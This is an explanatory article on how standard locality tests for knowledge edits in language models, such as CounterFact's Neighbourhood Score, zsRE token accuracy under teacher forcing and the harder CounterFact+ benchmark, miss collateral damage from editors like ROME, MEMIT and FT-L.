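# Why standard neighbourhood tests of knowledge edits miss collateral damage

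## Knowledge edits and the standard test of their locality

A large language model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Many facts show up in these probabilities. After "The Space Needle is located in the city of", to take the example with which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) open *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, a GPT model puts "Seattle" first. A knowledge edit is a targeted change to a trained model that replaces its answer to one such fact. Researchers write the fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, so an edit has the form

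$$(s,\ r,\ o_{\text{old}}) \;\rightarrow\; (s,\ r,\ o_{\text{new}})$$

The old answer is the object the model gave before the edit, and the new answer is the object the edit installs. An editor is a method that makes these edits, usually by changing a small part of the model's weights.

The practical reason to edit models is that they go out of date and retraining them is expensive. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) inserted the results of the November 2022 US elections into GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. The edited model rated the new facts more likely than the old ones on all of the edit prompts and on 94% of the rephrased ones. But most test edits insert falsehoods. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for this. When the new answer is false, it is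 clearer that it comes from the edit and not from the model's training. A false answer also starts with a low probability, which makes the edit harder than one that promotes an answer that was already likely.

An edit should also leave alone everything it was not aimed at. The literature calls this property locality or specificity. Without it an edit can succeed in a useless way. Suppose an editor changes Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to baseball, and the model now answers "baseball" for Kobe Bryant and Magic Johnson too. The edited fact is in place, and the model is worse than before. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, write the two demands as a single objective, in which the editor looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise

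$$\sum_{i}\mathcal{L}_1\big(f_\theta(q_i),\,y_i\big)\;+\;\lambda\sum_{j}\mathcal{L}_2\big(f_\theta(q_j),\,y_j\big)$$

The first sum runs over the facts to change, the second runs over a sample of queries whose answers should stay the same, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second sum. The two terms conflict. When Meng and colleagues raised a similar weight in their editor, locality on GPT-J improved steadily, but edits became less successful.

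A local edit can change other answers that depend on the edited fact. After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, a model placed the tower across from St. Peter's Basilica, which is the kind of change a successful edit should produce. Collateral damage is any unwanted change outside the edited fact and what follows from it.

### Three editors

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, changes one weight matrix in a middle layer of the network. It treats the matrix as a lookup table in which a vector for a subject retrieves a vector for what the model associates with that subject. To make an edit, it writes one new pair of vectors into the table.

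MEMIT (Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer) extends ROME by spreading the change over several layers, six of them in GPT-J. It can insert thousands of facts in one batch.

FT-L, or constrained fine-tuning, applies ordinary gradient training on the new fact to a single layer. After each step, it clamps every weight to within a small distance of its original value, 0.0005 for GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters). The ROME paper calls it FT+L.

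### One record from CounterFact

The usual test of locality comes from CounterFact, a data set of 21,919 false facts that Meng and colleagues built to evaluate ROME. Its first record is about the French actress Danielle Darrieux. The edit prompt is "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is", the old answer is "French" and the new answer is "English".

Two paraphrase prompts test whether the edit carries over to other wordings. One is the sentence "An album was recorded for Capitol Nashville but never released", followed by "Danielle Darrieux spoke the language". The edit generalises if the model now assigns a higher probability to "English" than to "French" on this prompt too.

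Ten neighbourhood prompts then test locality. They use five wordings and cover eight people:

| Wording of the prompt | Subjects |
|---|---|
| The mother tongue of … is | Léon Blum, François Bayrou |
| The native language of … is | Montesquieu, Raymond Barre, François Bayrou |
| … is a native speaker of | Michel Rocard, Jacques Chaban-Delmas |
| …, speaker of | Maurice Genevoix, Melchior de Vogüé |
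| …, a native | François Bayrou |

All eight neighbours are native speakers of French. Neighbours share the edited subject's *old* answer, and the model should still answer "French" for each of them.

Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues describe the choice of neighbours in a way that can mislead. They write the edit request as (Darrieux, mother_tongue, English) and then explain that CounterFact takes the relation and object from that request and looks for true facts that match the pair. Read literally, this would produce native speakers of English. The sentence is a slip, because their own example is Montesquieu and their formal definition just before it requires neighbours for whom the original, correct object holds. The record does contain people who share the new answer, including J. R. R. Tolkien, George Orwell and Meryl Streep, but they are in a separate list of "attribute prompts" that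 is not used in the locality score. A final list contains prompts, such as "Danielle Darrieux was born in", that are used to start free-form text about the edited subject.

The construction is mostly automatic. Each record starts from an entry in ParaRel, an earlier collection of facts with hand-written templates for each relation. The new answer is sampled, with weights, from the objects that ParaRel lists for the same relation, so a city is replaced by another city, for example. To find neighbours, Meng and colleagues queried the public database WikiData for other entities with the same relation and the same old answer. They then filled the templates with the entities' names and sampled ten of the resulting prompts. For an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower out of Paris, the query might return the Louvre and the Champs-Élysées.

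### The Neighbourhood Score

Write $P^*$ for the edited model's probabilities and $N$ for the set of neighbourhood prompts. The Neighbourhood Score (NS) is the share of prompts on which the old answer beats the new one:

$$\mathrm{NS}=\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{p\in N}\mathbf{1}\big[P^*(o_{\text{old}}\mid p)>P^*(o_{\text{new}}\mid p)\big]$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. The Neighbourhood Magnitude (NM) keeps the size of the gap:

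$$\mathrm{NM}=\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{p\in N}\big(P^*(o_{\text{old}}\mid p)-P^*(o_{\text{new}}\mid p)\big)$$

For example, using invented numbers, if the edited model gives "French" a probability of 0.30 and "English" 0.05 after "The native language of Montesquieu is", the prompt counts as a pass and contributes 0.25 to the magnitude. Liu and colleagues describe the comparison as using the average likelihood per token when an answer is several tokens long. Neither formula uses the probability of any other word in the vocabulary.

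An unedited model scores below 100% because it gets some of the facts in the set wrong. GPT-2 XL starts at 78.1%, GPT-J at 83.0%, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a more recent model that Liu and colleagues tested, at 89.3%. An editor's NS is therefore meaningful only when compared with the same model's score before the edit. The other reference point is 50%, the expected score from ranking the two answers at random.

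This comparison is still the norm. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) calls it the standard protocol, and *MetaKE* (2026) calls it common practice. *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres* (2025) uses a stricter variant, in which the model must rank the old answer above every other possible answer.

Some recent papers give the formula with the inequality reversed. *MoEEdit* (2026) and *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) both print it with the new answer as the more probable one, and *EvoEdit* (2025) describes it that way in words. Taken literally, this version would give a perfectly local edit a very low score. The reversal is probably a copying error from the formula for edit success, which has the same form as the correct locality formula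 but with the inequality pointing the other way.

### zsRE and teacher forcing

The other common test uses zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), a question-answering data set whose edits insert true facts. One record asks what year the Panzer 58, a tank, was commissioned. The record tests generalisation with a rephrased version of this question and locality with a single unrelated question, "When did the wave hill walk off end", whose reference answer is "16 August 1975". According to *EvoEdit*, these unrelated questions come from Natural Questions, a separate question-answering data set.

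The score here does not compare two candidates. It checks whether the tokens of the reference answer are the model's first choices. For answers longer than one token this usually involves teacher forcing: the evaluator feeds the model the correct earlier tokens at each step, instead of letting it continue from what it would have written itself. With a question $q$ and a reference answer $y_1,\dots,y_n$, the token accuracy is

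$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\Big[y_j=\arg\max_{w}P^*\big(w\mid q,\,y_1,\dots,y_{j-1}\big)\Big]$$

A stricter version gives credit only if all $n$ tokens match.

Teacher forcing hides errors because the evaluator replaces each wrong token with the correct one before the model predicts the next. Suppose the reference answer is "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" and the model would have begun with "Stanford". The model gets the first token wrong, but the evaluator then supplies "Massachusetts", and the model will very likely continue with "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was.

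An experiment by Liu and colleagues shows how much this matters in practice. They asked the unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct to answer 2,000 of the zsRE locality questions in its own words, and a second model judged whether each answer agreed with the reference. Only about 33% did. On those questions the token accuracy under teacher forcing was 40.6%, and on the questions where the model's own answer disagreed with the reference it was still 37.6%. So nearly all of the score has little to do with whether the model knows the answer. The strict version fails in the opposite direction. It gave 0.5% even on the questions the model had answered acceptably, because the model seldom words its answer exactly as the reference does.

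Teacher forcing also inflates measured edit success. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) reports that every editor's success rate fell when the model had to continue from its own tokens, and that the weaker editors' rates fell most. For this reason, *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) treats scores from the model's own decoding as a core metric.

### What close neighbours were for

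CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts were a response to a weakness of zsRE. On GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues found that the zsRE locality score stayed between 23.2% and 24.9% for all seven editors and editor variants they tried, compared with 24.2% for the unedited model. They concluded that the score is "not a sensitive measure of model damage". Its questions are drawn at random from a huge space of facts, so they are unlikely to test the facts that an edit changes by accident.

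Edits are most likely to spill over to related subjects. An editor that has learned "mother tongue questions get the answer English" is far more likely to be wrong about Montesquieu's mother tongue than about the date of a strike in Australia. The designers also chose neighbours because they lie close to the edited subject in the model's internal representations, so a weight change that affects one is more likely to affect the others. They wanted a hard test for over-general edits, and the test works for that purpose.

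The results below are from the ROME paper, for single edits to GPT-2 XL on 7,500 CounterFact records. All figures are percentages, except the magnitude, which is in percentage points. FT fine-tunes one layer without the clamp. The editors KE and MEND train an auxiliary network to predict the change in weights, and MEND-CF is MEND trained on CounterFact.

| Editor | New answer wins, edit prompt | New answer wins, paraphrases | NS | NM |
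|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 5.0 |
| FT | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | −6.2 |
| FT-L | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 3.5 |
| KE | 84.3 | 75.4 | 30.9 | −11.0 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | −11.6 |
| MEND-CF | 100.0 | 97.0 | 5.5 | −69.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 4.2 |

MEND-CF looks excellent in the first two columns. But on about 19 of every 20 neighbourhood prompts, the new answer displaced the old one, so the editor had more or less taught the model to give the new answer regardless of the subject. Sample texts from the same paper show a milder form of this failure. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the models edited with KE and MEND also wrote that the physicist Robert Millikan worked in medicine. FT-L has good locality, but its edits often fail when the prompt is reworded. Only ROME did well on all three counts, and one ROME edit lowered the model's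 locality by less than three points, as measured by the neighbourhood prompts.

NS also detects damage that builds up over many edits. After 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, Meng and colleagues measured an NS of 73.7% for MEMIT, against 83.5% for the unedited model. ROME, applied one edit after another, ended at 50.2%. Its success on the edit prompts was also 50.2%, so the model was choosing between the two answers roughly at chance. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) tracked NS edit by edit and found that it fell continuously under both ROME and MEMIT. However, NS can also stay high when the edits fail, as with MEND, which scored 83.0% after the 10,000 edits because it had barely changed the model.

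### Prompts that stand alone

The Darrieux record treats its two kinds of test prompt differently. Both paraphrase prompts open with an unrelated sentence before they come to the subject. The neighbourhood prompts have nothing in front of them. A second record, which changes the American football player Percy Snow from a linebacker into a goaltender, follows the same pattern: one paraphrase prompt begins "It is found in the Indomalayan realm", while the prompts about Clay Matthews Jr. and other linebackers begin directly with the question or the name. (The sample record in the ROME paper, on Gazi University in Ankara, has no such opening sentences even in its paraphrases.)

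Extra context thus makes the test of the new fact harder. ROME and MEMIT both account for this by optimising the new answer over randomly generated texts placed before the edit prompt, so that the edit will hold in varied contexts. In the neighbourhood test, no text precedes prompts such as "The native language of Montesquieu is", and none of the ten prompts mentions Danielle Darrieux. The Neighbourhood Score therefore describes the edited model only in contexts that don't mention the edited subject.

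## What a comparison of two answers cannot register

The Neighbourhood Score depends only on which of two probabilities is larger, so many other things can change without affecting it. Suppose a model has been edited to place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris, and we test it with a neighbourhood prompt about the location of another museum in Paris.

| Next token | Before the edit | After the edit |
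|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Rome | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Vatican | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| All others | 0.30 | 0.20 |

NS counts this prompt as a success because Paris (0.30) is still more probable than Rome (0.20). But the probability of Paris has halved, that of Rome has quadrupled, and that of Vatican has risen sixfold. In total, 0.40 of the probability has moved. If the model samples its next token from these probabilities, it will now produce "Vatican" as often as "Paris".

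*Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?* (2024), a study of edits to Llama-3, describes NS as the percentage of nearby facts that "remain unchanged after an edit". Many readers probably interpret the score that way. The museum's location counts as unchanged under that description.

### The yes-or-no threshold

NS scores every prompt on the right side of the threshold the same. In the example, the gap between Paris and Rome fell from 0.55 to 0.10 without lowering the score. A far smaller change can make a prompt fail. If the model had started with Paris at 0.11 and Rome at 0.10, and the edit had swapped the two numbers, the prompt would have counted as a failure even though each number had moved by only 0.01.

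Real prompts are probably closer to the second case than to the first. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues measured the average gap on CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts before any edit and found 0.04 for GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters), 0.05 for GPT-2 XL and 0.07 for GPT-J, all far below 0.55. These averages include prompts on which the new answer was already ahead, so they don't give the typical distance from the threshold.

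Graded scores such as the Neighbourhood Magnitude avoid this problem. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) uses another graded score, which runs from 0 to 1 depending on how much the edit changed the model's predictions. Most papers still lead with the yes-or-no version.

### Changes to third tokens

The magnitude also leaves out the probability of "Vatican". Suppose the old answer has a probability of 0.10 and the new one 0.05, both before and after the edit. The edit could shift the other 0.85 to entirely different words without changing NS or the magnitude.

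The "Vatican" example comes from Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues, who used ROME to edit GPT-2 medium so that it placed the Louvre in Rome. They found that mentioning the Louvre then raised the model's scores for words related to Rome, including "Vatican". An edit that raises the score of one word can also raise the scores of related words, which a comparison of two answers leaves out.

Results from Park, Kim and Jo (2025), in *SUIT*, give a lower bound on how often a third token beats both the old answer and the new one. They kept only the CounterFact facts that the unedited model produced by itself, made 1,000 edits, and checked whether the old answer to each neighbourhood prompt beat the new one and whether it was still the model's first choice. One of their editors was AlphaEdit, a successor to MEMIT that restricts its weight change to directions that should leave existing facts unchanged.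 After AlphaEdit's edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the old answer beat the new one on 72.7% of prompts but was still the first choice on at most 31.0%, the best result from three batch sizes. So on at least four prompts in ten, the old answer beat the new one but a third token was the model's first choice.

The choice of score also changes the measured gap between editors. SUIT, the editor that Park and colleagues propose, leads AlphaEdit by about 12 points in the two-answer comparison (84.4% against 72.7%) and by 43 points when the old answer has to be the first choice (74.2% against 31.0%).

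### Prompts that the unedited model already fails

On GPT-2 medium, NS is 75% before any edit, so the model already ranks the new answer above the old one on a quarter of the prompts. An edit cannot lower the score on these prompts, however much it changes the model's output.

An edit can also turn failures into passes, and these gains hide losses on other prompts. Suppose the unedited model passes 80 of 100 prompts. If an edit turns ten passes into failures and eight failures into passes, NS falls only from 80% to 78%, although the ranking of the two answers has changed on 18 prompts. The score can even rise. Liu and colleagues used MEMIT to make 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with the term that protects other knowledge at 100 times its usual weight. NS rose from 89.3% to 89.7%, while the model's first choice of token changed on almost 5% of the prompts.

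Low scores are just as easy to misread. After Park and colleagues made 1,000 edits to GPT-J with MEND, the model did not rank the old answer first on any neighbourhood prompt, but the two-answer score was still 53.9%, close to chance. An NS of 65% therefore does not mean that 65% of the nearby facts have survived.

Park and colleagues filtered the facts in advance, so every unedited model started at 100%. This limits the test to facts the model readily produces, which may be the hardest for an editing method to dislodge.

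### Reference answers that the model never gave

The starting scores are low partly because the reference answers come from a data set and not from the model. The NS formula and token accuracy on zsRE both check the edited model against these reference answers instead of the unedited model's own answers, on the assumption that the two would match.

Papers from 2026 still do this. *MuEdit* (2026) scores locality as the accuracy of predictions that "should remain unchanged". *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) describes its zsRE references both as answers from the data set and as the model's answers before the edit, as if these were the same.

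They mostly differ on zsRE, as Liu and colleagues showed when they audited the unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The team repeated the audit on CounterFact, again with gpt-5-nano as the judge. All figures below are percentages, and exact match requires the whole reference answer.

| Data set | Model's own answer | Share of prompts | Exact match | Usual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | agrees with reference | 33 | 0.5 | 40.6 (token accuracy) |
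| zsRE | disagrees | 67 | 0.0 | 37.6 (token accuracy) |
| CounterFact | agrees with reference | 51 | 35.7 | 97.6 (old answer beats new) |
| CounterFact | disagrees | 49 | 0.0 | 81.2 (old answer beats new) |

Weighting the zsRE rows by their shares gives an overall token accuracy of 38.6%. About 25 of those points come from questions where the model's own answer was different.

CounterFact does better, but about 40 of the unedited model's roughly 90 points also come from prompts on which the model's answer disagreed with the reference. The model passes if it ranks the reference above one particular false alternative. For example, a model that places a Paris museum in Lyon passes if it gives Paris a higher probability than Rome. Such a prompt can still detect the new answer if it leaks, but it can't show that the edit preserved the fact, because the model didn't hold it before the edit.

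Some of this disagreement may arise because CounterFact's prompts are the beginnings of sentences and have many reasonable continuations, not because the model lacks the knowledge. After "François Bayrou, a native", the model could well name his birthplace, and a judge looking for his mother tongue would have to call that inconsistent.

### Right answers in other words

Few of the zsRE answers that the judge accepted pass exact match, because exact match counts differently worded answers as errors, such as "MIT" when the reference is "Massachusetts Institute of Technology".

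Park and colleagues found the same mismatch when they tried to filter zsRE as they had filtered CounterFact. They required Llama-3-8B-Instruct to produce the reference answers, including those for the locality questions, and only 144 of 19,086 records were left. The model tends to reply in sentences. Its first token was "the" in 4,902 cases and "he" in another 388, and no reference begins to match until the model gets past such words. Their example is the question of which airport China United Airlines is part of. The reference is "Beijing Nanyuan Airport", and the model might write "China United Airlines is part of Beijing Capital International Airport". (This answer is also wrong, since it names a different airport. Exact match can't separate the two kinds of error.)

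The obvious fix is to use the unedited model's own output as the reference. Park and colleagues do this for zsRE by checking whether the edited model still produces the opening tokens of the original response. *KLOD* (2026) measures the share of token predictions on which the edited and unedited models agree. An unedited model then scores 100% by construction, and correctness no longer depends on the data set's answers. However, *KLOD* still uses teacher forcing, so the problem of long answers can still affect its score.

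### Long answers with predictable endings

A model's probability for a long answer is a product with one factor per token. In logarithms it is a sum:

$$\log P(y\mid q)=\sum_{t}\log P\big(y_t\mid q,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}\big)$$

In the earlier example of "Massachusetts Institute of Technology", only the first term depends much on the question $q$. Token accuracy still weights all four words equally, so a model that would have named another university can score 75%. The agreement measure in *KLOD* has a similar weakness. An edit can change the first token and leave agreement at 75%, because both models complete the name once they are given its beginning.

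How the evaluator combines the tokens determines whether predictable endings distort the two-answer comparison. Liu and colleagues describe the score as the average likelihood per token in their main text, but as the product of the token probabilities in their appendix. The two scores can favour different answers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the old answer is the single token "Oxford", with probability 0.20. The new answer is "Massachusetts Institute of Technology", with 0.01 for the first word and 0.95 for each of the others.

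| Rule | Oxford | Massachusetts Institute of Technology | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply the token probabilities | 0.20 | 0.009 | pass |
| Average their logarithms (shown as a probability) | 0.20 | 0.30 | fail |

Under the averaging rule, the long answer wins because its ending is easy to predict, even though the model would almost never begin it. Multiplying favours short answers instead, since every extra token can only lower the product. Both distortions mostly disappear if the two answers share an ending. Liu and colleagues' example compares "Illinois Institute of Technology" with "Massachusetts Institute of Technology", so the first word determines almost all of the difference in score.

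*The Mirage of Model Editing* measured how teacher forcing affects edit success. One method it tested was GRACE, which stores edits in an added module and leaves the original weights unchanged. With a task instruction before the question, GRACE scored 41.2% on Llama-3-8b under teacher forcing and 3.6% when the model had to continue from its own tokens. Most of the 41.2% therefore came from tokens the model got right only because the evaluator had supplied the ones before them.

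Teacher forcing also ends the answer at the length of the reference, so the evaluation leaves out whatever the model would have written next. In another of the paper's experiments, the model wrote its own answer without an instruction, and a second model judged it. ROME's success rate was 95.4% when the evaluator cut the answer to the reference length and 47.8% when the model stopped by itself. Some edited models repeated the answer over and over, and others contradicted it, as in "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd".

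These experiments concern the edited fact, but the paper also reports locality under both styles of evaluation. Llama-3-8b was edited 1,000 times in succession with WISE, which also keeps its edits in a separate memory. Locality was then 74.3% by the usual method and 10.4% when the model wrote freely and a judge read the result. The two methods differ in prompt, decoding, stopping rule and scoring, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap is due to teacher forcing alone.

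### Scores that rise after editing

On zsRE, edited models often score higher on locality than the unedited model, which should have the best possible score if locality means that nothing else changes. Liu and colleagues made 2,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct with MEMIT at its usual settings, and token accuracy on the locality questions rose from 38.5% to 43.4%, while exact match rose from 0.2% to 5.2%. Token accuracy also rose on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (38.6% to 45.8%) and slightly on GPT-2 XL (24.9% to 26.5%). Taken at face value, these scores mean that the edits improved the models' answers to unrelated questions.

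Liu and colleagues point out the anomaly and note that earlier studies have it too, but they treat it as another reason to distrust the score and don't explain it. The most likely explanation is the form of the answers. Each zsRE edit trains the model to follow a question immediately with a short answer. Two thousand such edits could train Llama-3 not to start with "the" or repeat the question, which would bring its answers closer to the bare style of the references without adding any knowledge.

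Several of the numbers fit this explanation. Exact match depends heavily on the form of the answer, and it rose from near zero. On CounterFact, where the model completes a sentence and has less of a format to learn, the same editor raised exact match only from 21.3% to 23.4%, and NS fell from 89.3% to 87.7%. But nobody seems to have tested the explanation directly. One test would be to tell the unedited model to answer in as few words as possible and see whether its score rises by a similar amount.

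The edits changed the model's top-ranked token on more than half of the zsRE locality questions while its locality score improved.

### The case for the two-answer score

The comparison is easy to run. It needs only the probabilities of two short strings from one model and a baseline score from the unedited model, with no judge and no other stored outputs. The result is a percentage, which is easy to read. Harmless changes also tend not to affect it. If an edit makes a model a little more likely to write "the city of Paris" instead of "Paris", NS will usually stay the same, while measures of the whole output distribution, such as KL divergence and top-k overlap, will register a difference that no user would mind.

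The neighbourhood score (NS) does detect the failure it was designed for. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues found that NS on GPT-2 medium fell from 75% to 52% with FT-L but only to 72% with ROME, which clearly separated an editor whose changes spread to these prompts from one whose changes mostly didn't. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, RLedit, which trains an auxiliary network to produce its weight changes, lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score from 89.3% to 49.2%, a drop large enough to reveal serious damage without a subtler measure.

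Milder damage also lowers NS, roughly in order of severity. As Liu and colleagues relaxed MEMIT's protection of other knowledge, the score on CounterFact fell almost consistently on all three models they tested. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, though, it varied by only 2.6 points while the protection varied by a factor of 10,000. A large fall in NS is good evidence of collateral damage, but a fall of a point or two is compatible with very different amounts of it.

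## Test prompts that mention the edited subject

A ROME edit lowers GPT-2 medium's NS by only about three points on the usual neighbourhood prompts, which never name the edited subject. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues also tested the edit that moved the Louvre to Rome on prompts that mentioned the Louvre before turning to something else. After such a mention, the edited model completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome". In this effect, which they call "loud facts", the new association is so strong that mentioning the edited subject produces the new answer even when the question is about someone else. The edit also raised the model's highest logit (a token's raw score before conversion to a probability), which suggests that it did more than replace "Paris" with "Rome" in answers about the museum's location.

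### A hackathon finding

Hoelscher-Obermaier and two teammates found the effect in November 2022, at a weekend hackathon on interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. The organisers published the project's abstract in *Results from the interpretability hackathon*, a post on the forum LessWrong. In the abstract's example, the edited model completed the prompt "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from" with "Rome". The model cannot have copied "Rome" from the prompt, which does not contain the word. The edit request does not mention people or birthplaces either. It consists of the subject "The Louvre", a template ending in "is located in" and the new answer "Rome", as given by jas-ho, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face who posted a GPT-2 XL with the same edit.

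The team also found that the edited model did not place the Louvre in Italy. The edit therefore failed to change an answer that follows from the Louvre being in Rome, but changed the model's unrelated answer about Obama's origins. Loud facts also seemed to appear after fine-tuning, though more rarely. The team proposed a harder score, Specificity+, and predicted that it would detect the problem, but the abstract gives examples without rates. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who judged the entries, called the project "a clever minimal example of finding a hole in the ROME paper's metrics" and added that those metrics were still better than the ones in other papers.

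Other experiments with ROME, posted on the same forum in the second half of 2022, came close to finding the effect. After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, GPT-2 mentioned Rome in texts about the tower more often than the unedited model had mentioned Paris, although the pattern was less clear for edits to other places. But these texts were about the edited subject, where the new answer belongs. The hackathon abstract appears to be the first report of the new answer appearing in reply to an unrelated question.

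### How CounterFact+ changes the prompts

The 2023 paper turned the hackathon proposal into a benchmark, CounterFact+. For each edit, the test works as follows:

1. Edit the model, for example by changing Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English.
2. Take the ten neighbourhood prompts from the CounterFact record, such as "The native language of Montesquieu is".
3. Put the edited sentence in front of each one: "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is".
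4. Compare the two answers as before. The model passes if "French" is more probable than "English".

The added sentence is an edited-subject context, meaning text that names the edited subject and comes before an otherwise unrelated test prompt. It has nothing to do with Montesquieu, so the right answer is still "French". Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues call the benchmark dynamic because the prompts depend on the edit. An edit about a different French speaker would put a different sentence before the same question about Montesquieu.

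In the hackathon example, "Louvre is cool" supplies only the subject's name, while the CounterFact+ sentence also supplies the relation and the new answer. In two of the ten Darrieux prompts, the question repeats the wording of the added sentence, as in "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The mother tongue of Léon Blum is". This repetition makes "English" a likely continuation for any language model, edited or not.

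Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues tested ROME and FT-L on GPT-2 medium, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, and MEMIT on the two larger models. They made one edit at a time, even with MEMIT. They estimated uncertainty with the bootstrap, resampling their results 1,000 times with replacement, recomputing the average each time, and taking the range that held 99% of the averages. For NS, these ranges are only about one point wide. They account for chance in which test cases entered the average, but not for how much the scores would change if the added sentence were worded differently.

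### Scores with the edited sentence in front

The table gives the Neighbourhood Score as a percentage, with and without the added sentence.

| Model | Editor | NS on CounterFact | NS on CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | None | 75 | 46 |
| | FT-L | 52 | 21 |
| | ROME | 72 | 11 |
| GPT-2 XL | None | 78 | 52 |
| | FT-L | 71 | 38 |
| | ROME | 76 | 14 |
| | MEMIT | 77 | 32 |
| GPT-J | None | 83 | 63 |
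| | FT-L | 79 | 54 |
| | ROME | 79 | 33 |
| | MEMIT | 82 | 40 |

ROME on GPT-2 XL shows the largest fall, from 76% to 14%. With the edited sentence placed before each test prompt, the new answer beat the old one on about six prompts in seven.

The ranking of the editors also reverses. ROME or MEMIT scores best on every model on CounterFact, but FT-L does on CounterFact+. On GPT-2 medium, ROME goes from 20 points ahead of FT-L to 10 points behind. On GPT-J, ROME and FT-L have almost identical 99% intervals on the usual test (78.6% to 79.6% and 78.6% to 79.5%), but FT-L is 21 points ahead when the sentence is added.

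This does not make FT-L the better editor, because its edits often fail on reworded prompts. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues include it only as a simple baseline. Its failures on reworded prompts and its good score on CounterFact+ may be connected. An edit that hardly carries over to other wordings of its own fact probably installs a weaker association, which would also affect unrelated contexts less.

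The Neighbourhood Magnitude shows that, with ROME, the new answer won many of these comparisons by more than a narrow margin. On GPT-2 XL, the magnitude fell from 0.04 on CounterFact to −0.38 on CounterFact+, so the new answer was ahead by 38 percentage points on average. On GPT-J, it fell from 0.05 to −0.12. MEMIT's averages on CounterFact+ are much closer to zero, at −0.06 on GPT-2 XL and −0.02 on GPT-J, so some of its failures may well be narrow.

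### How much of the drop is copying

The unedited models also do worse on CounterFact+. GPT-J falls from 83% to 63%, GPT-2 XL from 78% to 52%, and GPT-2 medium from 75% to 46%, so GPT-2 medium gives the false answer a higher probability than the true one in more than half of cases. No edit can have caused these drops. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues suggest recency bias, the tendency of language models to favour answers that have just appeared in the prompt. An edited model has the same answer in its prompt, so some of its drop must come from copying too.

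The remedy is to compare each edited model with the unedited model on the same prompts. For a test $T$ and an editor $e$, define the loss as

$$L_T(e)=\mathrm{NS}_T(\text{unedited})-\mathrm{NS}_T(e)$$

On GPT-J, ROME's loss is 4 points on CounterFact (83 − 79) and 30 points on CounterFact+ (63 − 33). FT-L's loss grows less, from 4 points to 9. The table shows the loss for every combination, first on CounterFact and then on CounterFact+.

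| Editor | GPT-2 medium | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-L | 23 → 25 | 7 → 14 | 4 → 9 |
| ROME | 3 → 35 | 2 → 38 | 4 → 30 |
| MEMIT | not tested | 1 → 20 | 1 → 23 |

The objection therefore explains most of the drop for FT-L but not for ROME or MEMIT. When the edited sentence comes first, the unedited GPT-J's score falls by 20 points and FT-L's falls by 25. ROME's score falls by 46 points and MEMIT's by 42, so the objection leaves 26 and 22 points unexplained.

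Subtracting the scores limits how large a drop can appear when the unedited model starts low, because a model that passes only 46% of the prompts can lose at most 46 points. Dividing the edited model's score by the unedited model's ranks the editing methods in the same order. On GPT-J, FT-L reaches 86% of the unedited model's score on CounterFact+, MEMIT about 63% and ROME 52%. On GPT-2 medium, FT-L reaches 46% and ROME less than a quarter.

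The corrected figures also show that the two editors do damage in different circumstances. On GPT-2 medium, FT-L loses 23 points when the prompt doesn't mention the edited subject, and only two more when it does. ROME loses almost nothing unless the prompt mentions the subject. The usual neighbourhood test therefore detects FT-L's damage reasonably well but misses nearly all of ROME's, which biases comparisons in ROME's favour.

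The correction also matters for judging the effect of model size. ROME's raw score on CounterFact+ rises from 11% on the smallest model to 14% and then 33% on the largest. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues saw preliminary evidence that edits to larger models are more specific, but warned that the unedited models also improve with size. Relative to the unedited models, ROME loses 35, 38 and 30 points, with no clear trend across the three sizes. FT-L's loss does shrink with size, from 25 points to 14 and then 9.

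The edited and unedited models receive the same prompts and differ only in their weights, so the edit must cause any remaining loss. It could do so in two ways. The subject's name might trigger the new answer on its own, as in the Obama example. Or the edit might make the model more likely to copy the new answer from the preceding sentence, perhaps because that sentence now matches the association in its weights. Both count as collateral damage, but only the first would occur in a text that mentions the subject without restating the false fact.

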